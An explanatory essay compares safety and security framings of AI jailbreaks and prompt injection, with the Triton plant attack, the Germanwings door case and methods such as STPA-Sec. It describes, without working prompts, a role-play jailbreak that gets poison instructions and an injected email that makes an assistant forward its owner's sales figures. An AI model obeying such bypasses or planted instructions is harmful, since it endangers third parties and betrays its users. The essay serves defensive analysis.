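# When a jailbreak is a safety failure, when it is a security failure, and why the difference matters

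## What a jailbreak is, and three ways to tell safety from security

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should have prevented. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Some users look for ways around the refusals, out of curiosity or because they want the answer.

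People call a successful jailbreak a safety failure when they focus on the harm the system can do to people or the world, whatever the cause, and a security failure when they focus on an adversary defeating a protection that the system should have kept. Aviation and nuclear power have long kept safety and security apart, with different specialists and rules for each. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) find that AI research has also developed along two somewhat separate lines. The label can determine which team in a company handles a jailbreak, how the company tests for it and whom it tells.

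### How developers layer their safeguards

Safeguards are measures to keep a model from causing or assisting harm. Developers use several together because each one sometimes fails.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects prohibited requests, many of them from red-teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail as an adversary would), and trains the model further until it is unlikely to comply with them. The training uses a fixed set of examples, so the model will usually refuse similar requests but may comply with one in an unfamiliar form. People who write jailbreaks search for such a form.

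A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard are early examples. Because the classifier sits outside the main model, a prompt can get past the model's refusal training and still fail when the classifier blocks the answer. But a classifier is also trained on examples, and Qi and colleagues note that attackers can craft inputs that evade classifiers too.

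Monitoring and account enforcement work on a longer timescale. Staff or software look for patterns across many conversations that a check on one message would miss, such as an account sending a hundred variants of the same refused question. The developer can then ban the account. A ban does not take back answers the user already has, and the developer cannot ban people from a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

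Jailbreaks differ in how much prohibited behaviour they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. For example, a certain phrasing might get a model to explain how to defeat one type of lock but nothing else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour, so whoever has it can reuse it for new requests. A developer may be able to repair a narrow jailbreak by adding similar examples to the training data. A universal one is more worrying because it suggests that the model's refusals share a weakness.

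### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often use "prompt injection" as another word for jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, objected to this in a blog post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines jailbreaking as attempts to subvert the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on a model. The application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere, and the model may follow instructions in the untrusted text. Willison holds that there is no prompt injection unless the two kinds of text are combined. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command.

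Willison's main example is a personal assistant that can read and send its owner's email. A stranger sends the owner a message that tells the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message in one stream of text and can't reliably tell which has authority, so it may obey the stranger. Prompt injection in this sense is text that a third party plants in material a model reads, so that the model acts against its own user or operator. Willison's definition is a little wider and would also cover a user who gets a translation app to talk like a pirate.

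Willison thought prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking. He thought the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, a model might help someone commit a crime they could not have managed alone, but he did not think he had heard of a real case. He wrote this in March 2024, and it now looks dated. Qi and colleagues, writing the same year, already expected the hazards to grow with the models' abilities, and in June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led to the suspension of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.

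The difference in who attacks whom has held up better. In a prompt injection an outsider turns the system against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A defence against one may therefore do nothing about the other. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks might block a sentimental plea for a napalm recipe but miss the instruction to forward the sales figures, which contains nothing obviously objectionable. He also grants that the categories overlap. Many chat applications keep some of their restrictions in instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and an injection can override those. Jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection.

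Confusing the terms can also lead developers to neglect a problem they should be working on. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison observes that developers who think prompt injection is the same as jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they see a model that prints a napalm recipe as the vendor's embarrassment, not their problem.

### The intent test

Engineers who protect power stations and telephone networks had the same trouble with "safety" and "security" years before chatbots based on large language models existed. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed the definitions then in use, applied their framework to the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. The name SEMA comes from two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious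 versus accidental. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) summarises the result: safety deals with accidents that may damage the environment, and security deals with malicious attacks that may harm the system and the environment. "Environment" here means everything outside the system, including people.

Each pair gives a test that works on its own. Under the malicious-accidental pair, a failure is a security failure if someone meant it to happen and a safety failure if it was an accident.

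Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two entirely by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They separate them this way because the two kinds of threat call for different tools, which they illustrate with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he receives and compares the two, which catches most accidental errors. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message to *m′* and attach CRC(*m′*), so that the checksums still match. To detect this, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot forge for *m′* because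 it depends on a secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold.

This is a good argument for asking about intent when choosing a defence, but a weaker one for classifying failures by intent afterwards. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, an exchange on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2015) pointed out that a system's properties determine the consequences in exactly the same way whether chance or intent makes it do what its owners do not want. STPA-Sec, an analysis method, likewise starts from the losses to be prevented and derives safety and security requirements together.

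Intent is also hard to establish. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016. A prompt injection can even happen without an attacker or any intent to harm. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that someone had set up to answer questions from the documentation for Willison's own software. When a user asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil, because the search step had fetched release notes in which Willison gave, as a sample command, an instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil.

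Lin and colleagues recognise that misuse strains their division. Deciding whether a given misuse is a safety or a security failure is, they write, an illustration of how complex the border is, and they place misuse at the intersection of the two fields. They try to divide it by its cause. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it, that is misuse in a safety context. If an attacker forces a model past its filters to get malicious code, that is misuse in a security context. In their summary of chatbot risks, preventing the model from generating inherently harmful instructions accordingly falls under safety, while defending against jailbreaks falls under security. The same paragraph of dangerous text could thus belong in either column, depending on how the user came by it. (Their example of forcing a model past its filters is one they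 label prompt injection; by Willison's definitions it would often be a jailbreak.)

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which Lin and colleagues discuss, divides the two differently. It counts preventing the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" as part of safety, and uses "security" to mean resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. If someone coaxed a recipe out of a chatbot for a criminal purpose, that would be a safety matter under this definition, however malicious the person was.

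### The direction test

SEMA's other distinction, between system and environment, doesn't depend on motives. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for sorting out the Chinese terminology, credits the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby with a compact version, in which safety concerns the system's harmful effects on its environment and security concerns the environment's harmful effects on the system. If a car runs over a pedestrian, that is a safety failure, while a thief copying the car's software is a security failure.

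An investigator can apply this test without knowing anyone's intent. It is harder to apply to the many real failures that involve both directions in sequence. For example, a hacker takes over the car's steering (environment to system), and the car then hits the pedestrian (system to environment). The proposal presents the formula as a guide to direction rather than a complete definition. It also describes the two effects as a loop, because a security event can become a safety accident and a safety mechanism can give attackers a new way in.

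Li and Hankin formalize part of that loop. They describe a system's state as a list of facts and specify which combinations count as safe and which as secure. A rule for safety may include a condition about security. In their hypothetical pipeline, keeping the pump and the valve running is safe only if the system is secure, meaning that attackers have jammed none of the three connections between the control units. In other states the two goals conflict. In one of their scenarios, a security patch accidentally disables a backup reaction that should have protected the pipeline. So a single event can be both a safety failure and a security failure, and repairing one kind of failure can cause the other.

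### The property test

Qi and colleagues offer a third way of looking at a jailbreak. They argue that the guardrail, which makes the system refuse, is itself a critical property, and that an attack that breaks it is a security failure even when the output is useless. They are replying to critics of jailbreak research, who object that when a model explains how to build a bomb, the standard example, its explanation is naive and impractical and so puts no one in more danger than before. The critics have a point if a jailbreak is judged by the harm it does.

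The idea comes from information security, where specialists protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. Refusing certain requests is one of a chatbot's intended functions, so a jailbreak that stops it from refusing violates its integrity, even if the resulting answer is harmless. For Qi and colleagues, this abstraction is useful because it lets researchers study attacks on guardrails while the models behind them are fairly harmless, and so be better prepared for models that are not.

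The property test is the easiest of the three to apply because it doesn't require identifying a motive or a victim. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how serious a jailbreak is. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear and a prompt that yields a working weapon design both break a guardrail. The test also depends on someone having specified what the model must refuse, because otherwise it is unclear what counts as breaking the guardrail.

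### One jailbreak, three verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and the chatbot refuses. The user then proposes a game in which the chatbot plays a retired chemist, and partway through the story the chatbot gives the instructions in character.

Under the intent test, the verdict depends on the user. If the user plans to poison a relative, the jailbreak is an attack and therefore a security failure. A novelist who wants a convincing scene has no malice, but the jailbreak is not an accident either, because the novelist set out to get past the refusal. "Intent" can mean the intention to bypass a safeguard or the intention to hurt someone, and the novelist has only the first. The developer may have only the transcript to go on, and it could read the same in both cases.

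Under the direction test, this is mainly a safety failure, because any harm would run from the system to the relative. A traditional security engineer would see no damage to the chatbot, since nobody has stolen data, the service still runs, and the next customer gets the same model. The user's words did act on the system first, but counting that as harm to the system means treating the chatbot's failure to refuse as damage, which amounts to applying the property test.

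Under the property test, the jailbreak is a security failure whether the user is the poisoner or the novelist, even if the instructions are wrong or available in any library.

| Event | Intent test | Direction test | Property test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious user asks plainly and the chatbot gives the instructions | Safety | Safety | Safety: the guardrail failed without an attack |
| A poisoner gets them by role-play | Security | Safety | Security |
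| A novelist gets them by role-play | Unclear | Safety, if anyone comes to harm | Security |
| A poisoner gets useless instructions by role-play | Security | No harm to sort | Security |
| A stranger's email makes an assistant forward its owner's sales figures | Security | Security | Security |

The tests agree on the cases at the top and bottom of the table but disagree on the role-play. In the email case, the attacker is an outsider and the victim owns the system under attack, as security engineers expect. In the jailbreak, the attacker is a customer with an account and the right to enter prompts, and the victim is a third party who may never have used a chatbot. The developer may lose nothing except reputation. The terms "safety" and "security" fit this arrangement badly because people developed them for problems like boiler explosions and burglaries.

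Qi and colleagues would divide a jailbreak into two stages. First, an adversary compromises a security property, which is a security failure. The damage that follows outside the system is then a matter of safety. This describes the event well, but a company, court or regulator must still decide which stage governs what happens next, and that decision depends on three practical questions.

**Who is responsible for the failure?** Safety and security researchers can each treat jailbreaks as the other field's responsibility. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded that research. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" in the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on the model.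 They also suggest that, under US law, a company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm, but one that followed best practice might not be if a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails, because the user's act may break the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, including what standard of care a court would apply.

**How does one test for it?** Safety engineers usually estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. If *L*(θ, *x*) is the loss when a model with settings θ receives the input *x*, they choose θ to minimise the average loss over inputs drawn from a realistic collection. Security engineers assume an opponent who picks the input, so they try to minimise the maximum loss over all the inputs that the opponent could send. The average and the maximum can differ greatly. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once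 in a million times contributes almost nothing to the average, but an attacker who knows how can trigger it every time. A refusal rate of 99 per cent on a fixed list of bad requests is therefore encouraging evidence that a model can handle careless users, but little evidence that it can withstand determined ones. Qi and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing a guardrail because attackers can break it, since it may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm. Improving the worst case can also worsen the average, as when training against attacks makes a model less accurate on innocent inputs.

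**How does one disclose it?** The two traditions give opposite advice. When the United States considered helping other countries with their nuclear installations, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because security details could expose the weak points of its own plants. Sharing a jailbreak is risky too, since a full description of one is also a set of instructions for using it. Security researchers usually handle this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, allow limited time for a fix, and then publish. This practice depends on the developer being able to fix the flaw, and on the developer's customers being the people who need protecting. With a jailbreak, the customers include the attackers, and no one has a list of the people at risk to contact.

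## The Triton attack of 2017: a security breach taken for a mechanical fault

Between June and August 2017, hackers twice shut down part of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. After the first shutdown, engineers looked for a broken machine and restarted the plant while the hackers were still in its network. The equipment that shut down was meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks, so the people responsible for it were used to thinking about accidents.

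### How a safety instrumented system works

A petrochemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. The safety system has its own sensors, a controller that compares their readings with fixed limits, and devices such as valves that the controller can close. For example, if the pressure in a furnace's fuel line rises too far, the controller cuts off the fuel. In a long 2019 account of the attack, E&E News compares the safety system to a household circuit breaker because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

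Such a system can fail by doing nothing when the process is dangerous, in which case people may die, or by stopping a safe process, which engineers call a spurious trip. A spurious trip is expensive but usually harmless, so designers make the controller shut the process down when it finds a fault in itself. The Saudi plant used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. They have redundant processors, and the controller stops the plant if the programs on those processors fail a comparison. A spurious trip can therefore come from a worn part or from a hacker's mistake while altering the program, and operators in the control room see the same thing in both cases.

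### The June shutdown

E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea that Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical set up as a joint venture. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) also names it, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says nobody had confidently identified the victim. The hackers got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Idaho National Laboratory dates the break-in to May 2017 at the latest, while Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, put it as early as 2014. The hackers then moved from the office network to the plant's control network, and from there to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

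In early June one controller tripped and halted production. Idaho National Laboratory says the hackers' malware set off the shutdown by accident. Julian Gutmanis, an industrial security specialist who investigated the later shutdown, described both at a conference in January 2019. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), he said the June inquiry included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis. The inquiry concluded that a malfunction had caused the shutdown, and the plant restarted after about a week.

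Accounts differ on what Schneider did. According to Gutmanis, whose talk Dark Reading also covered in *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), the company collected logs and diagnostics from the controller, checked its mechanics, studied the data in its own laboratory and dealt with what it took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider replied that it had not been on site, and that the customer had taken the controller offline, removed the main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could not tell whether an attack had caused the failure. It could only test whether the units performed their safety function. It found no fault and returned them. E&E News, like Gutmanis, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant.

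Even if Schneider's version is right, the inquiry had a serious gap. A processor that has lost everything in its memory, including malicious code, will pass a test of whether it works. "No fault found" was therefore compatible with an attack and did not explain the shutdown. Somebody nevertheless attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted on that basis.

The intent test would have been little help in June, because nobody suspected an attacker. The property test would have been more useful, since it would have led the engineers, even with no suspect, to ask whether the controller was still running the program they had installed. But to find out, they would have had to copy the memory before disconnecting the power, and people looking for a worn component have no particular reason to do that.

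### The August shutdown

The hackers ran their programs several more times in June and July. At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August (7 August, according to Dark Reading), six controllers shut down, and the operators on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. Idaho National Laboratory puts this second stoppage at ten days and the lost revenue at about $938,000. The controllers protected sensitive operations, including burner management, and Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion.

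This time the investigators searched more widely. They found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which the company normally kept apart. For a while they suspected an employee. Then Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. The malware, which security companies named Triton or Trisis, was disguised as Schneider's program for reading controller logs and let the hackers read and rewrite what the controllers ran. The hackers could have made a controller ignore a dangerous condition, and because they had also broken into the ordinary control system, they might have been able to create that condition too.

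The attackers probably did not mean to shut anything down in August either. E&E News reports that they wanted to keep their access and wait. Their altered code failed a comparison between redundant processors, which exposed them. When they realised that investigators had noticed them, they deleted their tools from the workstations and tried to stay in the network by other means. After the company introduced login codes sent by text message, they changed the phone numbers in its contact lists to receive the codes themselves. Petro Rabigh hired the security firm FireEye to remove them. The US Treasury later blamed a Russian state research institute and imposed sanctions on it, and in 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's programmers.

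Gutmanis holds that the mistaken diagnosis in June gave the attackers two more months, and that a proper investigation could have prevented the August shutdown. We cannot be sure, but the evidence favours him. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs that the hackers' activity could have produced before the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing 14 of them. Lists made in hindsight tend to overstate what people could have noticed, but the company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a well-known password-stealing tool. A security specialist would hardly have ignored that in the same month as an unexplained failure of the safety system.

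No such specialist looked, partly for organisational reasons, and the engineers responded as they normally would when a controller trips. According to Dark Reading, safety systems usually belong to engineering teams rather than security teams, and Triton was the first known incident to affect the engineering department. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX said in the same article that nobody had clearly defined which team had to make sure that security controls were in place and working.

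The division also affected who learned what afterwards. Gutmanis said his team shared its findings with Schneider, received nothing in return, and first heard the company's analysis when its staff presented it at a conference in 2018. Schneider said the customer had asked it to communicate only with FireEye. Schneider did publish the flaw in its controllers in late 2017, with advice for other owners. Dark Reading calls the company's openness unprecedented for an industrial control vendor.

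Jeffries and colleagues recommend that plants train operators to consider an attack whenever they deal with a fault, and arrange in advance for outside investigators to come. They also recommend an alarm that sounds when a controller enters programming mode, because the hackers could overwrite only those controllers that staff had left in that mode. Finally, they recommend protection that does not depend on software, such as pressure relief valves and dikes around hazardous liquids.

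### Four relations between safety and security measures

By 2017 engineers had been trying for years to analyse accidents and attacks together. Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, compared the available methods for designing industrial facilities and assessing their risks. Kriaa's doctoral thesis, *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (2016), describes four ways in which a safety measure and a security measure can affect each other, a classification Kriaa credits to Piètre-Cambacédès.

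**Conditional dependency** means that a safety requirement can be met only if a security requirement is, or vice versa. At Petro Rabigh, the safety controllers could protect the plant only as long as nobody had changed their programs. Security can also depend on safety. During an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens, and Kriaa notes that this can prevent staff from detecting an intruder.

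**Mutual reinforcement** means that a measure taken for one purpose also serves the other. Kriaa's example is the message authentication code, described earlier in the story of Alice and Bob. If a plant attaches such a code to its sensor readings to stop forgery, the code also catches accidental errors, so the plant no longer needs a separate checksum. The comparison between Triconex processors was a lucky case of mutual reinforcement, because a check that guards against faulty equipment exposed an attack. It would be unwise to rely on such luck, because hackers who learn what a check compares can try to satisfy it. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments what Triton can do.

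**Antagonism** means that the two requirements conflict. The standard example is an exit door in a restricted building, which fire engineers want unlocked and guards want locked. Software updates cause a similar conflict in a plant, where the security team wants to install them promptly but the engineers prefer to wait for a planned stop, because installing one may mean restarting a system that controls a continuous process. Kriaa also retells a story about a luxury car that thieves targeted unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock if the car rolled over, which it detected from weight on its roof, and thieves found that they could unlock it by jumping on the roof.

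A cockpit door shows how hard such a conflict can be to resolve. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced doors that intruders could not break down. The designers of the Airbus A320 also provided for pilots who lose consciousness. As a safety measure, a member of the cabin crew can enter an emergency code on a keypad, and if nobody in the cockpit responds within 15 seconds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a security measure overrides it. A pilot can use a switch to refuse entry and disable the keypad for five minutes.

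On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps. The locked door kept out the people who might have prevented the crash. All 144 passengers and six crew died, according to *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, a summary by the French air accident investigators, the BEA. The investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act and criticised the system of medical certification, which depended on pilots reporting their own illness.

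In its full report, BEA found that the people who wrote the door rules had assumed that any threat would come from outside the cockpit. It considered several other designs, including a fingerprint reader for the crew and a key that a pilot would take when leaving, but concluded that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. It recommended no change to the door because it considered a terrorist attack a greater threat than a suicidal pilot. European regulators had meanwhile advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. BEA saw some benefit in this but warned that admitting an extra person could itself create a security risk.

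**Independence**, one of the four relations, means that a safety measure has no effect on security, or vice versa. Engineers who overlook it can believe they have protection they lack. Suppose a plant installs a second controller identical to the first. If a component fails at random in one, the other will probably still work, so the plant is safer. But both run the same software with the same flaw, so a hacker who can take over one can take over the other. In August 2017, the Triton malware was on six controllers.

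### Two standards with two yardsticks

Industrial engineers have separate International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for safety and security. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic equipment, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Each grades protection from 1 to 4.

IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels. For a safety function that the plant needs at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function will not work when needed. For functions that operate more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 62443 uses security levels, which describe the means, resources, skills and motivation of the attacker that the protection should withstand.

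| Level | Safety integrity level: probability of failure on demand | Security level: the attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation |
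| 4 | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The same means and skills, with extensive resources and high motivation |

Entries in the same row are not equivalent. An unskilled attacker with network access may be able to compromise a controller that meets safety integrity level 3.

Engineers can use the first yardstick to calculate how often accidents will occur. Suppose that a process would reach a dangerous pressure once in ten years, a demand rate *D* of 0.1 a year, and that the shutdown function fails on demand with probability *p* = 0.005, which is within level 2. Accidents then occur at a rate of *D* × *p* = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. This multiplication works because the rise in pressure and the failure of the controller are independent, but an attacker can cause both at the same time. If such attacks succeed at a rate *A*, the total accident rate becomes roughly *D* × *p*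 + *A*. With one successful attack every 200 years, *A* is 0.005 and the total is 0.0055, eleven times the original rate. A controller ten times as reliable would lower the total only to 0.00505.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real omission. In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) observe that traditional safety assessment considers only physical failures, and they propose including cyberattacks in the same calculation. However, *A* is hard to estimate. Kriaa explains that accident hazards are fairly stable over time, so past records are a reliable guide, whereas an attack depends on the attacker's skills and motivation. Safety engineers therefore use probabilities routinely, while some security specialists reject them entirely.

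The second yardstick requires its user to decide which attackers to prepare for, but not to estimate how often they will attack. Schneider's head of cybersecurity described the Triton group as having unlimited resources, which would call for level 4. But a misconfigured firewall and controllers left in programming mode made the group's work easier than it should have been, and a much weaker attacker could have exploited some of the same mistakes.

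In 2019 the IEC published a technical report on using the two standards together, IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*. The report keeps a "safety domain" and a "security domain", each with its own staff and standard, and provides for a higher-level risk assessment that draws on both. It connects the two domains through the "security environment", defined as an area where all the relevant security measures are in place and effective. Safety engineers then analyse hazards within that environment.

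Ladkin, who criticised the intent test discussed in the previous section, objected to this on the same mailing list. Working from the near-final text, Ladkin (2019) pointed out in *IEC TR 63069* that safety engineers are to assume that the security environment works, although nothing in the procedure requires anyone to check that the list of threats behind it is complete. He called this rash, and preferred a European telecommunications standard that ties the environment to an explicit list of threats and attackers, so that a safety engineer can at least see what the list leaves out. In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) again criticised the concept of a security environment as too strong.

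The attack on Petro Rabigh supports the objection. Gutmanis said the plant had a secure architecture on paper, so an engineer who trusted the documented design in June 2017 had good reason to look for a mechanical fault. Dividing the work between two teams is reasonable, since few people are expert in both safety and security, but the teams then have to treat an unexplained failure in one domain as evidence about the other. They could do this by repeating the higher-level assessment in the IEC's report after each such failure.

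### From safety controllers to classifiers

A classifier does for a chatbot roughly what a safety controller does for a plant. Attackers also target it, and the chatbot's safety depends on the classifier's security just as the plant's safety depended on the integrity of its controllers.

The four relations carry over fairly well, and independence is probably the most useful. A developer who puts a second classifier behind the first gains little against jailbreaks if both learned from the same examples, because a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. The June mistake is also easy to repeat. Suppose a classifier lets through a dangerous answer, and an engineer adds the example to the training data and closes the case as a model error. The repair may be a good one, but unless somebody also checks what else that account sent that week, the developer will not learn whether the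 answer was a chance miss or one success among hundreds of attempts. The developer needs to have kept the logs to check this, just as the Saudi plant needed the contents of the controller's memory.

Other parts of the comparison fail. A plant usually has a safe physical state. When the fuel valve closes, the burner goes out, and the danger falls while people work out what happened. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a refusal, but the user can rephrase the request a few seconds later. Refusing can also do harm, for instance when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed pills. If the classifier misses a dangerous answer, the user still has that answer after the system is shut down.

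A classifier also has no random failure rate like a valve's. Valves corrode and stick, and engineers can test many of them and calculate how often one will fail on demand. A classifier fails on particular inputs and is likely to fail on them again, so its measured failure rate depends on which inputs the tester chose. This is closer to what IEC 61508 calls a systematic failure, such as one caused by a software bug. The standard addresses systematic failures mainly by prescribing methods of development and testing, because hardware failure statistics do not describe them. An AI developer who claimed a safety integrity level for a classifier based on its test-set score would lack the evidence that normally supports such a claim.

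The security levels seem to fit better because they describe attackers, but IEC 62443 assumes that sophisticated attacks take skill and money. With jailbreaks, this may be true only for the first person to find one. Once that person publishes a universal jailbreak, someone with no skill can copy it. A level 2 attacker may then be able to defeat a safeguard that only a level 3 attacker could defeat before, even though the developer has changed nothing.

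The attackers also start from different positions. The hackers at Petro Rabigh had to cross a firewall and two networks to reach a controller, whereas a jailbreaker starts as a customer. The IEC's report defines an "inside attack" as one by someone who has permission to use a system but uses it in a way its owners did not approve. Both a jailbreak and the Germanwings co-pilot's actions fit that definition. Stronger outer defences do little against either, because the attacker already has access.

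## STPA-Sec: one analysis for accidents and attacks

Analysts who begin by asking how attackers get in will therefore learn little about jailbreaks. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), William Young, a military officer, and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, propose beginning with the losses that a system's owners want to prevent. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to look for hazards in cars, aircraft and nuclear plants.

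### Losses before threats

Security specialists often start with a list of threats: who might attack, with what means and by what route. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) compared seven established methods and classed six as threat-oriented. Such methods work well against familiar attacks but less well for a new kind of system with little history. The list of threats also keeps growing, and defenders can't control it. If they guess wrong about the attacker, their barriers may be in the wrong place, and a defence designed for experts may not stop an amateur who finds a simple mistake.

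A list of losses is much shorter than a list of threats, and the system's owners can write it without knowing anything about attackers. Young and Leveson then want analysts to examine the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable, rather than focus on the threat that exploited it. Yu et al. compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

In the 2019 slides *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson calls intent the key difference between safety and security but adds that it usually doesn't matter in prevention. Intent helps classify failures after they happen, but a designer works beforehand and wants to rule out certain outcomes whatever their cause. Deliberate causes are still part of the analysis, but only at the end.

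The method is based on a theory of accidents that Leveson developed for complex systems full of software. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, but Leveson points out in *STPA Handbook* that components can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed. In one of Leveson's examples, navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

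Leveson treats safety as a control problem. People and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, and losses occur when they do not. This also describes a security breach, in which an attacker gets the system to cross one of those limits.

### The method step by step

Young and Leveson use the example of a ballistic missile defence system, in which radars, command centres and interceptor missiles work together to destroy incoming missiles. The analysts first list the losses, which for this system might include the death of a friendly pilot and the destruction of a city that the interceptors should have protected.

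Next, the analysts identify hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss, and defines a vulnerability the same way. Inadvertently launching an interceptor is a hazard because a friendly aircraft may be in the way. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, so this one becomes the constraint that the system must never launch an interceptor inadvertently.

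They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It sends control actions, such as "enable firing" or "launch interceptor", to the process below it and receives feedback, such as radar readings. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the state of that process.

The analysts examine each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The controller might give a command that causes a hazard, such as launching a missile at a friendly aircraft. It might fail to give a command that the situation requires, so that an enemy gets through. It might act too early, too late or out of order. Or it might continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) describes a drone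 that turns for so long that it stalls. Analysts also consider cases where the command is right but the equipment carries it out badly.

In the last step, the analysts write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in this step, where it adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. Suppose a controller fires on a friendly aircraft because its process model wrongly identifies the aircraft as an enemy. The model could be wrong because a sensor stopped working or because an adversary sent false readings. Carter and colleagues give the example of an armed drone whose operator must never fire when friendly forces are in the target area. The operator could break this rule in good faith if an attacker had disabled the sensor that should have shown those forces.

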